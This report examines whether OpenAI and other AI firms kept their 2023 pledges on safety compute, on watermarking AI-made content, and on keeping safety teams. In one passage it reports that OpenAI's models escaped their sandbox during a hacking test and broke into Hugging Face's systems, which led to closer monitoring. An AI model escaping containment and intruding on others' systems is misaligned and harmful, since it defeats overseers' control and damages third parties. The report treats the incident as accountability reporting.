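In the table, 100 units equals all the computing capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Each yearly figure is the average number of units safety researchers would use in that year of the pledge, and the total is the sum of the four years.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 stock every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
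| 5% of the 2023 stock every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Nearly everything in year four | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

After one year, a company following the first reading would have used twenty times as much computing power as one following the third, and both could say they were on schedule.

The 2023 stock also becomes less important as OpenAI grows. For illustration, this section assumes that the company's total compute grows 2.5-fold a year.

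| Date | Total compute (July 2023 = 100) | 20% of the 2023 stock, as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 100 | 20% |
| July 2024 | 250 | 8% |
| July 2025 | 625 | 3.2% |
| July 2026 | 1,563 | 1.3% |
| July 2027 | 3,906 | 0.5% |

The July 2026 figure is 20% divided by 2.5 three times, once for each year of growth. The share after three years would be 2.5% if total compute doubled each year instead, and 0.7% if it tripled.

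At the assumed rate, OpenAI could keep even the most demanding version of its pledge while giving the work little more than 1% of its compute in July 2026. A reader who takes "20%" to mean a fifth of the company's current compute would overestimate the pledge by a factor of about fifteen.

A fixed amount of computing power also becomes a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company grows. In July 2023, 17 units were 17% of OpenAI's computing power, but when year four began in July 2026, they were about 1.1%. A company that cared only about the literal total would have good reason to leave nearly all of it until the end.

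### What the team is reported to have received

Kahn published his investigation in May 2024, days after OpenAI closed the Superalignment team. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that it never got close to 20% of the July 2023 compute. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra GPU time between budget meetings, but the company's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. The team still published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

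These people spoke anonymously, some because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. After resigning that month, Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that the research was getting harder to do. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

The sources disagreed about when the shortage of computing power began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him. Sutskever, who had voted for the firing, stopped directing the team afterwards, so it lost its most influential advocate. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start, which, if true, makes it harder to blame on a later change of plan.

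Kahn's sources rule out the team having received 20% a year, but "far less" than 20% could still mean 5%. In April 2026, a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, gave a narrower range. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it said it actually got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

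The New Yorker passage does not specify whether the 1% to 2% refers to the 2023 stock or to the company's total at the time. The second reading would be more generous to OpenAI, because the total was presumably growing. At the assumed rate, the total would have slightly more than doubled by May 2024, so 2% of it would have equalled about 4% of the 2023 stock. That is still below 5%, and the real figure would be lower if people were counting chips rather than computing power, because the chips were old.

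The figures are consistent with the reading in which nearly all the computing power arrives in year four. They also cover only one team, and the pledge allowed others to contribute. The two articles may share some sources, so they may have fewer than ten between them.

The New Yorker also reported that when Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

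### OpenAI's reply to the senators

In July 2024 five US senators wrote to Altman with questions about safety, including whether OpenAI planned to honour the pledge. The copy of the letter from Senator Brian Schatz's office has two follow-up questions. If the answer was yes, the senators asked what steps OpenAI was taking to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research, and if it was no, they asked what percentage it was actually using. This wording let OpenAI avoid the question about the percentage by answering yes.

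Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied by letter on 31 July that OpenAI would keep its promise of 20% "over multiple years", in the words of BNN Bloomberg (2024). OpenAI maintained that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company, not just one team. Altman repeated the commitment on social media the next day, NDTV reported. The letter gave no figure for the compute OpenAI had used so far and no schedule for the rest.

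The letter also restated the pledge in slightly different terms:

| Part of the pledge | July 2023 post | July 2024 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 20% of the compute secured to date | At least 20% of the compute it had secured |
| Purpose | Superintelligence alignment | AI safety |
| Period | Four years | A multi-year period |
| Recipients | "This effort", with many teams contributing | Safety efforts across the company |

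OpenAI has a fair point about the recipients, since the original post mentioned many teams. The change of purpose is harder to defend. Work to stop ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice is AI safety, but it is not research on controlling systems smarter than people, and OpenAI distinguished the two in 2023. OpenAI also dropped the end date from its new description of the period, and that date was the only part of a schedule the pledge had.

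Zach Stein-Perlman, the researcher who had criticised the White House signatories' reward programmes, at first accused OpenAI of gaslighting the public about whom the compute was for. He later clarified that the pledge was for superintelligence alignment, not specifically for the Superalignment team, and conceded that its literal text may not require OpenAI to devote any compute to safety until 2027. He still thought OpenAI had violated the spirit of the pledge, because it gave the team neither the compute nor a plan for when it would arrive. He also thought OpenAI's wording encouraged people to confuse a fifth of its 2023 compute with a fifth of all its compute. The senators seem to have made that mistake when they asked about 20% of "its computing resources", and OpenAI did not clearly correct them.

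### What has come out since

Elon Musk's lawsuit claiming that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission went to trial in spring 2026 and might have brought out figures for safety compute under oath. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the company had become less focused on research and more on products. Under cross-examination she agreed that commercial products needed a lot of computing power but said the mission did not necessarily need it, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). On the last day of testimony, OpenAI's "chief futurist", Joshua Achiam, described the company as deeply committed to safety, Piedmont Exedra reported. Neither account includes a figure for safety compute. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk plans to appeal, KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported. The claims before the jury concerned a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so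 the verdict does not settle whether OpenAI kept this pledge.

A different 20% figure appeared in August 2026. OpenAI's models had escaped their sandbox during a test of their hacking skills and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI then introduced closer monitoring of its riskiest work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers. That percentage applies to the compute for some of OpenAI's current work, not to its 2023 stock of compute, and OpenAI did not present it as a report on the pledge.

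The choice of which monitoring to count might still decide whether OpenAI appears to have kept its promise. At the assumed growth rate, a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 compute was about 1.3% of its total in July 2026. If monitoring added 20% to the compute used by the work it covered, it would reach that amount by covering work that used just 6.4% of OpenAI's compute. OpenAI could count all of this monitoring under the broad wording of the 2024 letter, but under the 2023 wording it could count only the part that puts research on superintelligence alignment into practice, and people would argue about how large that part is.

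### What could be called a breach before July 2027

The four years end on 5 July 2027. Until then, OpenAI's best defence is that it still has time to fulfil the pledge. A lack of progress after one year does not by itself breach a four-year commitment.

On the most literal reading, OpenAI could use this defence almost until the final day. If it owes 20 units of compute for one year, and its total compute reaches about 3,900 units by July 2027, it could provide the whole amount by giving safety researchers all its machines for two days. Even the 80 units in the first row of the table would take little more than a week. Nobody would do this, but because it is possible, outsiders cannot show from the numbers alone that OpenAI has left it too late.

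Still, the literal reading, which would let OpenAI provide all the compute at the end, is a poor one. OpenAI wrote in the present tense that it was dedicating the compute, and it hoped to solve the problem within the same four years. Researchers also need the results of one experiment to design the next, so a huge amount of compute in the last month would be worth much less to them than the same amount spread over four years.

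On a fair reading, the pledge therefore requires substantial use of compute every year, though not necessarily equal use. It allows a slow start, because a new team needs time to hire people and design experiments. But this team was asking for more compute and being refused. If the reports are accurate, compute use in the first year fell seriously short of the pledge, and probably breached it unless other teams were doing a great deal of superintelligence alignment work. OpenAI has not published figures that would show whether they were.

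OpenAI might also have abandoned the pledge before it was due. Murati's reported remark that the pledge was never realistic suggests abandonment rather than delay. In 2026, according to Tech Brew, the New Yorker asked to speak to OpenAI's researchers on existential safety, and a representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." But Murati's remark was private and reported by others, and the representative may have been confused by the term. Kwon's and Altman's public assurances in 2024 also make it harder to prove that OpenAI gave up the pledge, though they prevent the company from arguing that the pledge lapsed with the team.

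### The record that would settle it

OpenAI probably has most of the evidence already, because it budgets compute every quarter. To check the pledge, an outsider would need to know

- how much compute OpenAI counted as secured on 5 July 2023, and in what unit
- how much its teams have used for superintelligence alignment in each quarter since, adjusted for the speed of the chips
- which projects it included in that figure
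- whether it had a plan, written in 2023 or soon after, for spreading the compute over four years.

OpenAI's plan for allocating the compute would be especially useful. If it scheduled most of the compute for 2026 and 2027, for instance because OpenAI expected to need stronger models to experiment on, then the team's small share in the first year was intended. If there was no plan, the argument that OpenAI could wait until the fourth year to provide most of the compute looks like an after-the-fact excuse.

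If OpenAI considers its compute figures commercially sensitive, it could set the July 2023 stock at 100, as in the tables above, and publish only the quarterly use on that scale. Competitors would learn little about its present capacity.

Someone independent would have to confirm the numbers. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Checking old compute budgets is closer to accountancy, but the arrangement shows that OpenAI can give outsiders access under agreed rules on security and publication. It could give an auditor similar access before July 2027, and confirm that the "multi-year period" in its letter to the senators still ends then.

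## Pledges to develop tools that identify AI-made content

The 2023 pledge on identifying AI-made content should be easier to judge than the pledge on compute. Outsiders can make an image with ChatGPT and check whether it carries a mark, but they can't see how OpenAI divides its computing power. Several signatories have clearly built tools to identify AI-made content, so the argument is mostly about what more the pledge required them to do, and how soon.

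### What the companies promised

In the fifth commitment of the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), each company promises to develop "robust mechanisms" for marking audio or visual content from its public systems with a watermark, a record of its origin (its provenance), or both. The mark must identify the service or model but need not identify the user. Each company also promises to develop tools to determine whether an item came from its own system.

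The pledge leaves out text, the default voices of AI assistants, and images and audio that nobody would mistake for reality. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version for the September signatories, kept the same wording. The omission of text was easy to miss. DW's *AI*, a 2023 news story from the German broadcaster, listed text among the things the companies would watermark, although it also quoted a White House official as saying that "it applies to audio and visual content".

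The pledge sets no deadline, level of accuracy or share of output that must carry a mark. The White House said the companies were making their commitments "immediately", which suggests when work should start but not when it should finish. Wang and colleagues turned the pledge into four yes-or-no questions: whether a company marks audio, whether it marks visual content, whether it has a checking tool, and whether it works with others on standards. The answers don't show how many of a company's images carry a mark.

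"Robust" is the only word in the pledge about quality. A European Commission (2026) study of ways to mark AI text uses much more specific criteria. It assesses how well each technique separates AI text from human text, how well it withstands editing, how consistently it works, how hard it is to forge, how easily people can check it, and whether one detector could serve many providers. The White House could have listed criteria like these in 2023 even without knowing what scores to require.

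### How the tools work and how they fail

Signed metadata is a record attached to a file that describes where the file came from. The main standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls the record a Content Credential. The issuing company signs it cryptographically, so anyone can check who issued it and whether someone has altered it since. But the record is separate from the picture itself, so a screenshot doesn't copy it, and converting or re-saving the file can also strip it, as Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns.

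A watermark is a pattern in the content itself. Google's SynthID, for example, changes an image in ways that people don't notice but matching software can detect. A watermark can survive the loss of the metadata, though OpenAI says compression, cropping, added noise and format conversion can degrade it.

A watermark in text has to go into the choice of words. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing among likely next tokens, which are words or parts of words. The developer can use a secret key to bias those choices so that certain tokens appear slightly more often. Someone with the key can measure the pattern over a few hundred tokens, but short passages give too weak a signal. Rewriting or translating a passage also replaces the tokens that carried the signal.

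People use "detector" for two different tools. A mark reader looks for a particular company's metadata or watermark, so it can't identify content from a system it doesn't support. A classifier uses features such as phrasing or odd shadows to estimate whether a machine made the item. It needs no mark, so it can examine any content, but its errors can lead to false accusations, and it tends to become less accurate as generators improve.

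Even a good watermark detector leaves some doubt about whether AI made something. It can miss AI-made content that came from an older model or has since lost its watermark. It can also find a watermark in text that a person wrote, since someone who asks Claude to proofread their own essay can get watermarked text back.

OpenAI has published test results for its text watermark. In Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, the figures are about 80% of 200-token passages caught, with a target of wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked ones. After someone changes a quarter of the words, the detector catches 17%. Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 passages of that length, 100 of them by ChatGPT, and the detector meets its target:

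| | ChatGPT passages flagged (of 100) | Human passages flagged (of 900) | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 80 | 9 | 10% |
| A quarter of the words changed | 17 | 9 | 35% |

In either case, a company could truthfully say that it had developed a tool to identify its text. Few schools would want to punish anyone based on the evidence in the second row.

### From building a tool to showing a label

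Viewers benefit only if a company develops a tool that marks AI-made content, releases it and switches it on by default, and the platform where the content ends up reads the mark and displays a label. Suppose a company's users make 1,000 realistic images. If 900 carry a mark, 500 of those reach a social network with the mark intact, and the network labels half of them, viewers see labels on 250 images. They see no labels if the company develops the tool but leaves it off.

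In the heading of the White House commitment, companies promise to "develop and deploy" mechanisms, while the detailed text mostly repeats "develop". Together, the two seem to require a company to build a marking system and use it on the new AI systems the commitment covers. The commitment does not require platforms to display the result, even though Google and Meta run some of the platforms where people see the most AI images. OpenAI concedes that labels "only help where people encounter content".

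In a 2024 letter to Senator Mark Warner, OpenAI wrote that it had begun attaching C2PA metadata to images from its DALL·E 3 model earlier that year. According to Signal and Syntax (2026), OpenAI announced on 19 May 2026, 34 months after the pledge, that it would add SynthID watermarks to its images, and previewed a public tool for checking whether an image came from OpenAI.

Whether this was too slow depends on what "robust" means. The pledge allowed provenance records or watermarks, so OpenAI could argue that metadata was enough. C2PA is also an open standard, so people didn't need OpenAI's own tool to read the record. But a record that disappears in a screenshot is hardly robust. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) largely accepts this, explaining that watermarks preserve a signal when the metadata does not survive. Amazon, a competitor, had also moved faster. In a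 reply to the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, Amazon's Schrantz (2025) wrote that the company's Nova Canvas image model already used both invisible watermarks and C2PA metadata. OpenAI's two years with metadata alone look like a shortfall, and perhaps a breach if "robust" sets any minimum standard.

The main developers had reached different points by late 2026, though the information on Amazon dates from January 2025:

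| Company | What it marks | How |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Images, audio, video and Gemini's text | SynthID |
| OpenAI | Images and audio; text in the EU, from October 2026 | Metadata and SynthID on images; a watermark in text |
| Anthropic | Text, and files such as PNG and JPEG images | A watermark in text; metadata on files |
| Meta | Images | Metadata and a watermark |
| Amazon | Images and video from its Nova models | Watermarks on both; metadata on images |

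Google has marked the widest range of content. While EU officials were still drafting a code on marking, the newsletter writer mvidmar reported that Google had applied SynthID to more than 10 billion items. The tool is therefore in real use, but the share of output that carries a mark is unknown without the total number of items Google's models produced. Google's representatives have had trouble keeping track of what is marked. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, someone answering for the company corrected an earlier reply after checking with the team, saying that text developers generate through the API does carry the watermark.

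The pledge covers little of what Anthropic makes because, as the United Nations University points out, Claude does not natively generate audio or video. Anthropic has nevertheless gone well beyond the pledge by watermarking text. It lists 19 models whose text carries a watermark in its own products worldwide. For six older ones, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes certain settings that control how the model picks words.

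Nearly all of this information comes from the companies themselves. An independent auditor could make a few hundred items with each product, run them through the checking tools, post them on the big platforms and count how many are labeled. The auditor would not need access to anyone's records.

### OpenAI's unreleased text watermark

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had had a text watermark and detector ready for about a year. According to The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, the company was divided over whether to release them. Releasing them seemed responsible but could hurt revenue, since some users said they would use ChatGPT less. If the report is right, the tool was ready within weeks of the White House pledge, and OpenAI held it back for about three years.

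That did not breach the pledge, which refers throughout to "audio or visual content". The White House official's remark makes it hard to argue that text on a screen counts as visual. People who had read that the pledge included text might feel let down, but their complaint is mostly with the press coverage.

The answer would be quite different if the pledge had covered text. The duty to mark new systems starts once the watermark exists. That normally helps a company that is slow to develop one, but it would have worked against OpenAI. Once the watermark existed, OpenAI would have breached the pledge by releasing any more powerful text model without it. OpenAI's best reply would have been that a watermark that fails after light editing isn't "robust", so it had not finished developing one. The 17% figure partly supports that reply, assuming the earlier version was no better. The commercial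 worries The Verge describes would not have excused a breach.

On 5 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would release a text watermark. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes the watermark as a response to the EU AI Act and still calls the technology early, with significant limitations. The company planned to mark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, "in the EU only" over the following weeks (quoted in Reece, 2026). Customers who use its models through the API could opt in. Two months earlier, OpenAI had said, without giving a date, that it was working on text "as standards and tooling continue to mature".

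### The laws that set dates

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. The law firm Cobalt notes that a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July, days before the marking duty began. The amendment gave companies four more months to comply for systems already on the market. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

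California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text, so it is closer to the White House pledge. It requires the hidden mark and the free tool for checking it that the companies promised in 2023. The state passed the Act in 2024 and substantially rewrote it in September 2026.

| Date | Where | What became or becomes due |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Marks on output from systems that reach the market from this date |
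| 2 August 2026 | California | Hidden marks and a free detection tool, for systems with over a million monthly users |
| 30 September 2026 | California | The same basic duties for smaller systems, with new rules for the marks and the tool |
| 2 December 2026 | EU | Marks on output from systems that were already on the market |
| 1 January 2027 | California | Duties for large online platforms, under a 2025 amendment |

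The EU dates come from the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The California Legislature postponed its Act by seven months from the original date of 1 January 2026, so legal deadlines slip too. But to postpone one, a legislature has to vote in public and set a new date, whereas OpenAI could hold back its text watermark without announcing anything. The 2027 date matters most to viewers because it begins to cover the platforms that the White House pledge left out. The National Law Review lists further Californian duties for 2028.

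The Californian law also gives one possible meaning of "robust". According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the hidden mark must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with" and work with the company's checking tool. It must also include the company, the system and its version, and the time of creation. Companies have to do this only as far as it is technically feasible, which may be a large exception. InfoQ (2026) reported that open-source developers were offering tools to counter new watermarks within hours of their introduction in the summer of 2026.

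Neither law guarantees that an ordinary reader can check everything. Anthropic offers a free checker for files, but limits its text detector to selected businesses and certain organisations, such as regulators, journalists, researchers and schools. OpenAI is also starting with researchers. One reason to limit access is that anyone with unlimited use of a detector could keep editing a passage until the mark disappeared.

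### Whether a legal deadline ends the old pledge

A company that marks its images because a law requires it has still kept its 2023 pledge, though its reasons affect how much credit the pledge deserves. OpenAI reportedly held back a finished text watermark until two months before a legal deadline, which suggests that it acted because of the deadline and the fines rather than good intentions.

The White House commitments were to last only until regulations covered substantially the same issues. California's Act covers marking AI-made content and providing tools to check for it, but not the companies' promise to work with their peers on a shared technical framework, so that promise should continue.

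A new law does not excuse earlier delay. Suppose a signatory launched several powerful image generators after 2023 and was still not marking their images by August 2026. Amazon had marked its images by January 2025, so a reasonable time would almost certainly have run out. The company would have broken the pledge before the law took effect, and marking its images under threat of a fine would only end the breach.

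The laws' effect on the pledge outside their own regions is less settled. The pledge has no territorial limit, while the laws protect people in particular places. OpenAI's decision to watermark text by default only in the EU shows that a company can follow a law region by region. If a signatory did the same with images, it would have a weak case that a Californian or European law had released it from its promise to everyone else.

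## What closing a safety team shows about a pledge

A company that has made an undated pledge can always tell critics that it will do the work later. That claim is harder to believe once the company has closed the team that was supposed to do the work. Outsiders rarely see a company's budgets or its managers' intentions, but they usually find out that a team has closed and when.

An effort pledge, such as a promise to invest in safety research, requires continuing work, so if the work ends with the team, the company soon falls short. With a result pledge, the result may not be due yet, and the closure is only evidence about whether the company will ever achieve it. In both cases, a critic has to show that the work stopped, because people who leave one team can do the same work on another.

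### Giving up a contract by conduct

In contract law, a party renounces its duty when it shows, by words or conduct, that it will not perform. The other side can then treat the contract as broken immediately, even if performance is not due for years. Because this result is drastic, judges require conduct that clearly amounts to a refusal. Slowness and bad management are not enough, which is partly why Astea's months of delay did not entitle its customer to end the software contract.

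The Restatement (Second) of Contracts also covers a promisor who voluntarily does something that makes it unable, or apparently unable, to perform. The California Supreme Court considered both kinds of conduct in *Taylor v. Johnston* (1975). A customer had booked the stallion Fleet Nasrullah to breed with his two mares in 1966. The stallion's owner sold the horse to buyers in Kentucky and told the customer that the booking was cancelled. That was a repudiation, but after the customer threatened to sue, the seller arranged for the breeding to take place in Kentucky. The stallion's new handlers then repeatedly postponed the breeding in favour of other mares, until the customer gave up and sued. He lost because the season was not over and the stallion was still available. The court held that conduct alone is a refusal only if the promisor "puts it out of his power to perform".

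A large AI company can hire more researchers, whereas there was only one Fleet Nasrullah, so by this standard closing a safety team would almost never amount to renunciation on its own. It could if the pledge had a deadline too close for the company to build a new team. The case also suggests that a company can undo much of the damage by giving the work to another group with enough people and money.

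Critics of a public pledge can reasonably ask questions on weaker evidence than a court would require, because they are not trying to end a contract. They should have evidence closer to the court's standard before saying outright that a company has abandoned its pledge.

### The closures since 2023

In this table, AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that can do most of the work people do.

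| Date | Team | Related pledge or aim | Company's explanation | Where the staff went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Microsoft, ethics and society | Applying its own AI principles | Product teams would do more of the work | Most had already moved within Microsoft; it laid off the rest |
| November 2023 | Meta, Responsible AI | White House commitment on societal risks | The work should happen throughout the company | Mostly to generative AI products |
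| May 2024 | OpenAI, Superalignment | Superintelligence alignment, with 20% of its 2023 compute | Deeper integration with research | Both leaders resigned; some staff moved to similar work |
| October 2024 | OpenAI, AGI Readiness | White House commitment on societal risks | The team's departing head announced the change | Economists to the chief economist; others to various teams |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity | A routine reorganisation | All seven to other roles |
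| July 2026 (disputed) | OpenAI, Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks | The team still exists | Senior staff in existing teams lead each subject |

Microsoft closed its team four months before it signed the White House commitments, so the closure is not evidence about them, but what managers said at the time is still useful. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that the team had about 30 people in 2020 and that a reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to about seven. In a recorded meeting after that cut, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team that Microsoft's leaders wanted OpenAI's latest models in customers' hands "at a very high speed". When staff asked whether the team would disappear, he said it was "evolving", with more of the work moving into product teams. About five months later, the remaining members learned on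 a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

Montgomery's reassurance held for less than half a year. However, Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and Platformer counted three groups still working on the subject.

The closure of the Superalignment team is the most damaging to a specific pledge. When Jan Leike resigned as the team's co-leader, he complained about more than computing power. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, quote him as saying he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its "core priorities". Because he gave reasons, his resignation is better evidence than an unexplained one, though he had lost an argument inside the company and was giving his side of it.

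A company can let members of a closed safety team look for other jobs internally and still lose some of the team's work. When OpenAI's AGI Readiness team closed, its economists moved together to a new group under Ronnie Chatterji, the company's chief economist, Quartz reported. Miles Brundage, the team's departing head, did not specify how OpenAI was redeploying the others, according to Fortune (2024). Rosie Campbell, a team member, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that members could look for other jobs at OpenAI. She saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do, and left, The Mendocino Voice reported.

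Whether the Mission Alignment team did safety research is less clear. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, wrote that OpenAI had formed it to keep models safe and aligned with human values. But OpenAI called it "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission. If OpenAI's description is right, we can learn little from the closure about its research pledges. According to Data Phoenix, a spokesperson said the staff would do similar work elsewhere, but OpenAI did not disclose their assignments. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, took the new role of chief futurist, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed the chief futurist among the company's departures that August.

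### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had closed its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI denied closing the team. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for repeating the report and said the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team.

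The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. The disagreement seems to be partly about whether several groups with a shared boss still count as one team. Constantin worried that no single team could now see all the risks together, which could be true whatever OpenAI calls the arrangement.

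Much of the change may also have happened earlier. OpenAI set up a dedicated team in December 2023 under its first Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. In April 2025, Obsolete reported that the team's head had stepped down weeks before, and a spokesperson said several teams already shared the preparedness work. OpenAI published a new version of the framework the same day. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was broadly pleased with it but noticed that the company had dropped a promise to test models after training them to be better at risky subjects such as bioengineering.

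OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. A policy is in force and a named person is in charge, so the public evidence does not support the claim that OpenAI has abandoned this work. But OpenAI has narrowed at least one of the promises, and the team has had at least three heads since the end of 2023. OpenAI moved one of them, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in July 2024.

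A report that a team has closed can also keep circulating after it is corrected. *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classifies the closure as a hazard and omits OpenAI's denial.

### Whether the work continued on other teams

Companies usually say that closing a safety team spreads safety work through the organisation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the 2026 changes as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. This can make sense, because people who train a model can fix a problem while building it, whereas a separate team may only find it just before release. Goldman (2024) notes in *Exodus at OpenAI* that researchers mainly worried about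 future AGI also produced some of the most effective ways of controlling existing models.

Critics reply that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources for safety and a say in decisions (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). Former Microsoft staff made the more practical objection that product designers did not know how to apply the company's AI principles until the ethics team showed them. Without that expertise, telling every product team to be responsible for ethics may achieve very little.

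Having a dedicated team doesn't guarantee that the company will follow its advice. Microsoft's team warned that Bing Image Creator could copy living artists' styles and suggested blocking their names from users' requests. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking the names, but Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch in response to the team's concerns.

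Named leaders are the most easily found evidence that work has continued. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. It was the second time in under two years that the company had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. Someone was in charge, but these jobs change hands quickly. John Schulman, OpenAI's alignment lead, left for a competitor three months after the Superalignment team closed.

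There is less evidence about the staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Goldman in August 2024 that about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained. He described people "individually giving up" over several months, which suggests that the closure was not the only reason why they left. His estimate covers more than the Superalignment team, and he had left the company himself in April. But he said that some former Superalignment researchers were doing similar work on other teams, and he had little reason to flatter OpenAI, so his account is fairly good evidence that some of the research continued.

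Budgets would be more informative, but the companies have not published what they spent on these teams' work before and after the closures. Microsoft said its overall investment in responsible AI was growing, which could be true even if it had stopped everything the ethics team did. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that, even from inside the company, they never really knew which safety promises it had made, whether it had kept them or who was responsible for the work.

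The companies' explanation is most convincing for OpenAI's economists, who moved as a group, and least convincing for Superalignment. That team lost both leaders after a reported shortage of the computing power OpenAI had promised, and no public account shows which group took over its research programme.

### How much a closure should change an observer's mind

Closing a safety team is useful evidence that a company has given up on its pledge to the extent that closures happen more often when a company has given up than when it hasn't. Nobody has measured those rates, so the numbers here are invented to show the reasoning.

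Suppose companies have made 1,000 undated pledges, each with a dedicated team, and have since abandoned 300 of the pledges. They close the team in 80% of the abandoned cases, but also in 30% of the continuing ones, because they reorganise for many other reasons.

| | Team closed | Team still open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Continuing | 210 | 490 | 700 |
| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

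Of the 450 pledges whose teams closed, 240 are abandoned, or about 53%. An observer who initially saw a 30% chance of abandonment should therefore consider it about as likely as not after a closure. That is a large change, but a closure is still far from the clear refusal that a court would look for.

The result depends heavily on how often companies close teams whose work continues. If they close the team in 10% of those cases, the chance of abandonment after a closure is 77%. If they do so in 60%, it is 36%. OpenAI also shut its Sora video app in 2026, which suggests that its cuts and reorganisation went well beyond safety. A closure at such a company is weaker evidence of abandonment than one at a company that seldom reorganises. However, OpenAI has closed three such teams in two years, so someone might reasonably start with an estimate above 30% for the chance of abandonment.

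Other facts can change the estimate much more than the closure did. Each row below starts from 53% and adds one fact, again using invented rates.

| Additional fact | How often, if abandoned | How often, if continuing | New chance of abandonment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company says it is still committed | 90% | 95% | 52% |
| The team's head resigns | 60% | 40% | 63% |
| The company names a new leader and group for the same work | 20% | 60% | 28% |
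| New research on the promised subject appears within a year | 15% | 75% | 19% |
| Most of the staff move to unrelated work | 60% | 10% | 87% |
| The budget for the work falls by nine-tenths | 50% | 2% | 97% |

A statement of commitment barely matters, because nearly every company would make one. The budget matters most, since a company that is still trying would hardly ever cut it so deeply, but outsiders are least likely to learn about it. New research is easier to see, although a paper that appears two months after a closure may only report work that the old team had finished.

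The rows are not independent. When a respected leader resigns, colleagues may follow, and fewer papers will appear as a result. Counting the resignation, the departures and the drop in papers as three separate signs would exaggerate the case.

### Telling a reorganisation from an abandonment

After a real reorganisation, a company should be able to say who is now responsible for the pledge, which staff moved with the work and which projects they are continuing. It can do this without revealing anything about its products. OpenAI's answer about Preparedness, which named a head of safety and the subjects under her, was more useful than its answer about Mission Alignment, which gave no assignments. A fuller answer would also have included the number of people working on each subject before and after the change.

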